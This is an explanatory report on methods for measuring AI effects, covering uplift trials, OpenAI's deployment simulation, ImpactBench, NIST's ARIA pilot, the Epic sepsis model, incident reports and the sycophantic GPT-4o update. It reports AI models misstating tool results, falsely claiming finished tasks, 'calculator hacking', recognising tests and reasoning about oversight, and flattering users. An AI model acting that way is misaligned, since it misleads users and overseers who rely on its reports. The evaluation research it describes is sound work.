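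A trial's result becomes outdated as models improve, people get better at using them, and the tools available to the control group change. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating each result as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. An old trial can still show where people go wrong, such as by leaving out symptoms, and researchers can check whether newer models prevent those mistakes.

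Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model within hours, whereas a new trial needs new participants. The essay published by METR proposes a trial every six months and benchmarks in between. For example, if a trial shows little uplift from a model that scores 60% on a benchmark, a developer might assume the same of one that scores 62% but not of one that scores 90%. The plan is sensible, but researchers can learn little from one trial about how uplift changes with the score, so they would need several to make the benchmark a useful guide. The plan also works only for models that developers can restrict later, and a company cannot take back a model once it has let the public download it.

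The essay describes a shortage of people who can run randomised trials as a bigger obstacle than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The essay adds that once a team has recruited participants, letting them use another model is straightforward. But if every participant can use every model, the trial cannot show which one helped, and testing each model in a separate group requires more participants.

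Companies could also run trials as part of a normal release. Many give a new product to some customers before others, and if they chose the first customers at random, researchers could compare the two groups at little extra cost. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended making more use of phased releases. These trials would be better for studying ordinary use than weapons development, because few customers are trying to build weapons.

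Replacing the participants with language models would be faster still, but it has not worked well enough. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested this on past trials and found that models can reproduce how people behaved without correctly predicting how an intervention changed their behaviour. For example, a model might correctly predict that 60% of people will get vaccinated but fail to predict that a reminder raises the rate from 57% to 63%, which is the difference a trial is meant to measure.

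### Evidence from 2026 models

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the medical or laboratory experiments with models released that year. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August, still relies on Bean and colleagues' results to show what happens when patients use a chatbot. It is therefore unknown whether the gap between how well models perform alone and how well people perform with them has narrowed in either field.

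In safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic compared PhD-level biologists planning a biological scenario with and without AI. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although none of the plans was fully workable. The test shows that AI can help experts as well as novices, but it did not involve laboratory work.

In software, researchers have turned to records of finished work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that AI coding agents have at least doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, but notes that some colleagues disagree.

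Epoch AI, a research group, examined OpenAI's public Codex project. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes added up to more than an estimated 24 hours of work. However, the estimates may be wrong, and a contributor may submit several days' work at once.

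Neither analysis has a control group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as better staff or different projects. Together with METR's follow-up, they make it likely that AI now speeds up many experienced developers, but they don't show by how much. The slowdown in the 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. Newer chatbots may ask patients about symptoms they leave out, which would narrow the gap. But if only the chatbots' medical knowledge has improved, the gap may have grown.

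## Simulating use before release

A developer that has no time for a trial before releasing a model usually has many saved conversations between people and the previous model. It can replay them with the new model and count how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

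### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any it finds to the list of known ones.
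4. Count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a parent told the old medicine chatbot about a child's fever, answered a question about the child's weight and then asked what dose to give. The simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that question, and the new chatbot answers it.

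Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so these four releases allow three forecasts. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouragement of emotional dependence and false claims to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for these behaviours.

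The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, around the time of the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

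### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with an error factor:

error factor = larger rate ÷ smaller rate

The two rates are the forecast and the real one. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 has an error factor of 1.5, and so does a forecast of 6.7. The median across all the forecasts was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied:

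| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method worked best in the first row, where the simulation showed, before anyone looked at real use, that false reports about tools would triple. It failed worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21.

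A median error of 1.5 doesn't show that the simulation forecasts better than reusing an earlier model's rates, because misbehaviour rates often change little from one model to the next. The published figures for GPT-5.4 imply that reusing GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale has the same problem. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, since both correctly treat some misbehaviours as common and others as rare.

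The simulation did not beat the old rates in the main registered test. The p-value of 0.66 was far too high to suggest an advantage. The March forecasts had done no better, with a p-value of 0.64.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favours the simulation because selecting cases with large changes guarantees that a forecast of no change will be badly wrong. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

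The second comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these tests when deciding whether to release a model, so this comparison is closer to the choice a developer faces. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases across the three releases, one of these kinds became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

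That advantage rests on few cases. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content, for which every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. When small changes are included, both methods correctly predicted the direction of seven of that model's nine changes.

The simulation's estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were also more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmation because it corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

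To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 and had the same model generate the replies again. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but they did not, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. One suspected cause was that the simulation used different software from the public product to generate replies. OpenAI has since fixed this, but measuring how much the fix helped will require forecasts for later models.

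### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, the results of a safety test could be misleading. Replayed conversations should look less like tests because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its reply, for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

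| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included programming tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Many were easy to recognise as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real users seemed to be testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork, which partly explains why the figure for real use is not zero.

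The first row measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about one while it worked. The comparison is also a best case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that already contained its own replies. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies come from a different model, which might make the simulation easier to detect.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use.

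All six models studied did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Agents performed better when told what the test was for and worse when given a false purpose. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is, so a developer cannot correct the results by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are.

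### What replayed conversations miss

A simulation can reveal only misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. A service with a billion conversations a week would still have about 100 such failures every week. Developers could oversample risky conversations and correct for this, but Williams and colleagues leave that for future work.

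The auditor also has to detect new misbehaviour in the sample. In a retrospective test, the auditor found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced this behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one misbehaviour, which was fairly common.

Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities the old model lacked. If only the new version of a medicine chatbot can read photographs of pill bottles, few past conversations will contain such photographs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. Use also changes over time, even without a new model. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the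 next, although updates to OpenAI's instructions to the models may explain some of this.

Williams and colleagues' sample also excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If people are more likely to opt out before discussing their health or marriage, the forecasts will be least reliable for some of the most sensitive conversations.

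AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other constantly changing systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the tools the agent used. They tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

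This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look realistic to a language model, but not that they yield accurate forecasts. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the outcomes needed to check them.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. OpenAI does not propose the method as a replacement for other safety tests.

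### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat these simulations. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement for Transluce staff to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a public substitute for these conversations. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats.

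The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Both are above the median of 1.5 because a few large errors raise an average. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

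*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Errors were about 37 times as large for categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations used had no more than two messages from the user. Marking without access to the models' reasoning, as outsiders usually must, increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

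Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-risk conversations, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. They are unsure whether everyday conversations reveal a tendency to cause serious harm or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary mistakes. Neither ranking was checked against real use at the other companies, and an OpenAI model did the grading for WildChat.

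### Simulated users

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a conversation with the new model would develop. Evaluators can continue the conversation by having a language model play the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the MIT Media Lab, did this on a large scale.

ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each describing one good or bad behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning or flattering them excessively. For each metric, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Ten models went through every version, producing 48,540 conversations (809 × 6 × 10).

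In one simulated situation, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the chatbot to choose. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner, pressing for a direct answer and sometimes mentioning on the third turn that enrolment is about to close. The conversation lasts at most six turns. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judges whether the chatbot invited the learner to weigh the options.

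The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harm, from 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They did particularly badly at supporting learning. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas but then, under pressure, wrote the whole essay, which a test of only the first reply would not have shown.

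These percentages do not measure how often people encounter such behaviour, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. The project's reviewers judged the pressure to be significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they checked. ImpactBench is therefore better for testing whether a model gives in to persistent pressure than for estimating frequency. A deployment simulation is more suitable for that because its messages come from a sample of ordinary use.

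The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but this figure is weaker support for the results than it may appear. The 19 outside experts examined only 18 of the 809 metrics, and only four of these had more than one reviewer, so at most 36 conversations (nine per metric) could have had a true majority verdict. On those four metrics, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, so some of the criteria may be matters of opinion. The simulated user and the judge were also among the ten models tested, which could have biased the scores in their favour.

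Even a perfect judge would be assessing only text, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that when a model passes a metric for supporting independence, this does not show that anyone becomes more independent. The project's website still presents the results as "AI Nutrition Labels", on which GPT-5.6 Luna gets an F for promoting learning. A parent could easily take that grade to mean that children who use the model learn little, although no children took part in the assessment.

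The real people in a deployment simulation never see the new model's replies, so the replies cannot help or harm them. The check after release does not measure effects on people either, because it uses the same automated marker to count misbehaviour in the model's replies. If the marker misses a certain kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate however many people the lie deceives.

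Both projects, for example, looked for behaviour that encourages emotional dependence. OpenAI's marker found it in 32 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, about three times the forecast. In ImpactBench's test, the models showed such behaviour in 65% of the relevant conversations. The projects used different models and definitions, but much of the difference presumably comes from the pressure that ImpactBench's simulated users applied. Neither figure measures how many people became dependent on a chatbot, which researchers could learn only by studying the people themselves.

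## Field tests, usage data and incident reports

In a *field test*, researchers give an AI system to people in the setting it is meant for, or something close to it, and record what happens. *Usage data* are records of users' conversations with a product. An *incident report* describes a case in which somebody noticed that an AI system had caused harm or nearly done so. All three provide evidence closer to real effects than a benchmark score, but each is biased. People in a field test know that researchers are watching them. Usage data contain what people typed but seldom what they did next, and incident reports omit the harms nobody noticed and all the uses that went well.

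Evidence from real-world use is scarce even in medicine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models published up to early 2024, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. A later review covered 4,609 studies and found only 19 prospective randomised trials that used real-world data.

### The ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation. In model testing, evaluators send fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose.

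Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025) that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications did harmless tasks that stand in for riskier ones. A chatbot that discusses a television series without giving away the ending stands in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner that respects allergies stands in for personalised services that may be biased, and a travel planner stands in for systems that state falsehoods with confidence.

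Field testers chatted until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators judged 508 conversations. NIST combined these judgements with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means that the output met the needs of the intended use less well. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
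|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the television chatbot looked riskier in the field test than in the model test, while the meal planner looked much safer. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. The results suggest that fixed prompts can either understate or overstate risk, but the model tests used only three prompts for the television chatbot, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner. One of the meal planner's prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and a few odd prompts like this could explain its poor score in the model test.

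Field testers and annotators also disagreed. Users' answers gave the travel planner a risk score of 1.67, while annotators who judged the field-test conversations gave it 3.06. Users also rated the meal planner as less risky than annotators did, but they rated the television chatbot as riskier. User satisfaction is weak evidence that answers are correct, because a traveller may not notice that a recommended route does not exist. Annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of 741 judgements on this question, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times.

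The field test was less realistic than its name implies. NIST defines field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". The questionnaire asked how likely people were to cook the meal or take the trip, so it measured intentions. People completed it straight after the chat, so it could not record later impacts such as an allergic reaction.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in a related ARIA exercise and found 139 new ways to break them. NIST never released the findings, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

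### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is an older kind of AI that uses a patient's records to estimate their risk of developing sepsis. Epic, which makes the records software used in many American hospitals, developed the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The paper measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The model achieved 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported.

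The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. (Mondal and Bhardwaj describe all of these alerts as incorrect, but the 18% includes the correct ones.) Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so 1,000 stays would have looked roughly like this:

patients with sepsis = 1,000 × 7% = 70

patients with sepsis who got an alert = 70 × 33% = 23

false alarms = 180 − 23 = 157

Only about one in eight alerts was correct, and 47 patients with sepsis triggered no alert. Doctors who get about seven false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore the alerts.

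Epic's internal validation may have been correct for the definition of sepsis it used. In the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little meaning to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a good score could partly reflect their existing suspicions. Epic disputed the study, and the study's results did not apply equally everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83.

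Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, using scores recorded after each system had installed it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old model's at every site. Epic's internal validation had found a similar range, 0.83 to 0.86, so this time it was a good guide to accuracy.

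The published accuracy of Epic's sepsis model was a poor guide to how a particular hospital should use it. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the wrong threshold would miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, so the published accuracy does not cover some of the most urgent patients. Both studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis, but neither measured whether its alerts saved lives.

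### A medical study without patients

The company Hippocratic AI sells an AI telephone agent to health services. Clinicians made more than 300,000 test calls to the agent before it was in real use, according to the company's *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Bengio and colleagues describe these calls as real medical interactions. In an earlier evaluation of the same system, *Polaris* (2024), nurses played the patients because the company wanted expert judgements of the agent's skills.

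*Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that 6,234 nurses and doctors made 307,038 calls and flagged anything that worried them. The company's own nurses reviewed the flags, and doctors settled the difficult cases. The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% for the earliest version to 99.38% for the latest. The company's reports are not fully consistent, since one gives 96.79% for an early version and another gives 93.23%.

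This was an unusually large test before release, but it does not show what happens to patients. Clinicians probably describe symptoms more completely than members of the public, who left out important symptoms in Bean and colleagues' trial. If a caller missed an error, the call counted as correct because nobody else checked it. The study also compares versions of one product only with each other, so it cannot show whether test results differ from real use.

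The reviewers found no advice in the final version that risked severe harm, but the test could easily have missed rare errors. The published error margin implies that it included very roughly 60,000 calls with that version. Finding no cases in 60,000 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 20,000. In 13 months, the company's agent held nearly 2 million conversations with patients of one American health provider. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, about 100 of those conversations would contain such advice.

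The company's data from real patients have a different weakness, because the ratings leave out anyone who disliked talking to a machine and hung up. The company offered 1,627 patients calls to prepare them for a colonoscopy, and 30.8% completed a full conversation. The average rating was 8.65 out of 10, from only 460 people.

### What developers learn from conversations

Chatbot developers have more conversations than their staff could read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. In 2024, Anthropic described one solution, a system called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "advice about children's fevers". The system discards groups with too few users, and a final check removes descriptions that could still identify someone. Analysts see the titles and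 sizes of the groups, not the conversations.

OpenAI and several academic economists used a similar approach for a 2025 study of ChatGPT. Software classified about a million conversations by topic and purpose, and the researchers never read the messages. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Such findings help an assessor decide what to test. If many people ask a chatbot about their health, a safety assessment that covers only programming and weapons is too narrow.

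Usage data reveal much less about outcomes. In 2025, Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that users' messages tended to become slightly more positive as the conversation went on. The company acknowledged it could not tell whether the benefit lasted. People may sound happier because the chatbot helped, or because it flattered them. OpenAI estimated that year that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This indicates how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether the chatbot increased or reduced the danger.

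Data from feedback buttons comes a little closer to measuring outcomes. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed 4.5 months of use of an AI system built into hospital records and recorded whether clinicians accepted each answer. Acceptance is a sensible measure of usefulness to clinicians, but a busy doctor can accept a wrong answer.

Automated classification can also miss serious errors, as Lange, Mardi and colleagues found in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (2026). They analysed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a public German chatbot. A language model rated 1,803 of them good, 224 partly adequate and 8 inadequate. Experts assessed 45 of the flagged conversations in detail and confirmed five critical events. Clinicians then read a random sample of 100 conversations rated good and found critical errors in four.

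Four in a hundred sounds reassuring until one applies it to all the conversations rated good:

estimated missed cases = 1,803 × 4% = 72

The 95% interval for the 4% estimate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or from 29 to 177 cases. Even 29 is nearly six times the five cases that the flags had revealed. In one of the confirmed events, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot did not give the intended emergency response. The chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that commissioned it were among the study's authors, but only clinicians without ties to either decided which errors were critical.

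The random sample was small and cheap, and without it the operators would have believed their automated ratings. But the clinicians judged only text. People used the chatbot anonymously, so nobody could find out whether a user had followed bad advice or come to harm.

### Incident reports and the missing denominator

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts reports from anyone. Most are news articles. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, selects articles about harm from AI or events that could have led to it, and groups them by event.

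Both collections favour events that journalists find interesting. A lawyer who cites an invented court case makes the news, while a parent who gives a child slightly too much medicine on a chatbot's advice probably does not, and may never learn that the advice was wrong. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Invented figures for the medicine chatbot show what can go wrong when someone looks only at the number of reports:

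| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million |
| Injuries per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Injuries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 100 | 400 |

Reports have quadrupled, although the risk of injury per conversation has halved. The total number of injuries has doubled, so a health ministry still has reason to worry, but it should not conclude that the chatbot has got worse. Public databases contain only the last row, the number of reports. Developers know the number of conversations and could publish it, but the share of harms reported would still be a guess. Legal duties to report serious incidents may raise that share, which would increase the number of reports even if nothing else changed.

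One report is enough to show that a kind of harm is possible, and several similar ones can reveal a pattern. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the US database of medical device problems, where reports of devices failing for patients of particular races led to new government guidance on including those groups in trials before approval. Incident reports don't show how often a harm occurs, but they are a good source of ideas for tests that can measure it.

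### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively eager to please, or *sycophantic*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) makes this one of the best-documented cases of a product that passed its tests but failed in use.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on serious topics such as suicide. Experts chatted with the model, and a small group of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although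 OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the experts' unease and released the update.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

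Nobody knows how many people the GPT-4o update harmed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, but some of these cases predated the update, and the author would "love to know how often this actually happens".

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this reward probably weakened the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and their patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, then took approval as a sign that the training had worked. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have estimated users' approval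 more precisely but been just as misleading.

OpenAI responded by adding tests of sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the A/B test results are good. It said it would give more weight to experts' impressions and, for some releases, planned an earlier phase in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback. OpenAI admitted that it had not realised how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though it could have learned this from its own usage data.

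### Whether observation comes too late

Critics object that this evidence arrives after the harm, because people have to use a system before anyone can observe its use. For example, the operators of the German Parkinson's chatbot had done no structured safety study before launch. The software rated the conversations only after the 129 days were over, which was too late to help the user who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

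*Staged release* reduces the problem. The developer gives a new system to a small group, checks what happens, and then expands access or withdraws it. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. If the developer first released it to 300,000 users, it would harm about three people and have a 95% chance of harming at least one, so the developer could notice. If the developer immediately released it to 500 million users, it would harm about 5,000.

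The benefit of a staged release depends on how common the harm is. If the chatbot harms one user in ten million, the first stage has only a 3% chance of including anyone who is harmed, and the full release would still harm about 50 people. Slow effects, such as emotional dependence, may not appear before the next stage begins, and a small first stage cannot reveal effects that arise only when most of a country uses the same system. The developer must also look for the relevant harm. OpenAI's A/B test was a form of staged release, and it failed because the company measured whether people liked the replies.

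Researchers can check some systems against real outcomes without exposing anyone to their output. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched to the new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background. Doctors no longer saw its alerts, but the researchers could compare its scores with which patients later developed sepsis. A hospital could test a new model the same way before showing its alerts to doctors. This works because later events show whether the model's predictions were right. It would not work for a medicine chatbot, which affects people only if they read its replies.

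Observation after release is also the only way a developer can learn whether its tests predict harm, because it has to compare the test results with what happened to users. Epic's internal validation looked sound until others compared the model's scores with patients' illnesses. The revised model addressed some of the faults they found. The objection is right about the people who use the first version, but nobody can judge the tests for the next version without knowing those users' outcomes.

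Observing a staged release is least useful for harms that are catastrophic or irreversible. A developer cannot let a few users attempt to build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, or recall a model that the public has already downloaded. For these risks, the decision to release has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand, even though nobody can check that evidence against outcomes. Observation is more useful for frequent, visible and reversible failures, if the developer decides before each stage which outcomes to measure and what result would stop the release.

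## Measuring effects on groups, work and the economy

Trials and staged releases compare people who have an AI system with people who do not. The comparison can mislead when one person's use affects everyone else. Suppose 100 patients share a clinic, and an AI assistant saves each user 10 minutes by holding a spare appointment in case their plans change. Each spare appointment also makes each of the 100 patients wait 0.2 minutes longer.

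| Patients with the assistant | Each user | Each non-user | All patients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | saves 9.8 minutes | loses 0.2 minutes | lose 10 minutes |
| 50 | breaks even | loses 10 minutes | lose 500 minutes |
| 100 | loses 10 minutes | – | lose 1,000 minutes |

Each patient is 9.8 minutes better off with the assistant than without it, whatever other patients do. A randomised trial with 50 patients in each group would show a benefit of 10 minutes, even though half the patients in the trial would be worse off than before the assistant existed and none would be better off. To detect this loss, researchers would have to give the assistant to every patient at some clinics and to no patients at others.

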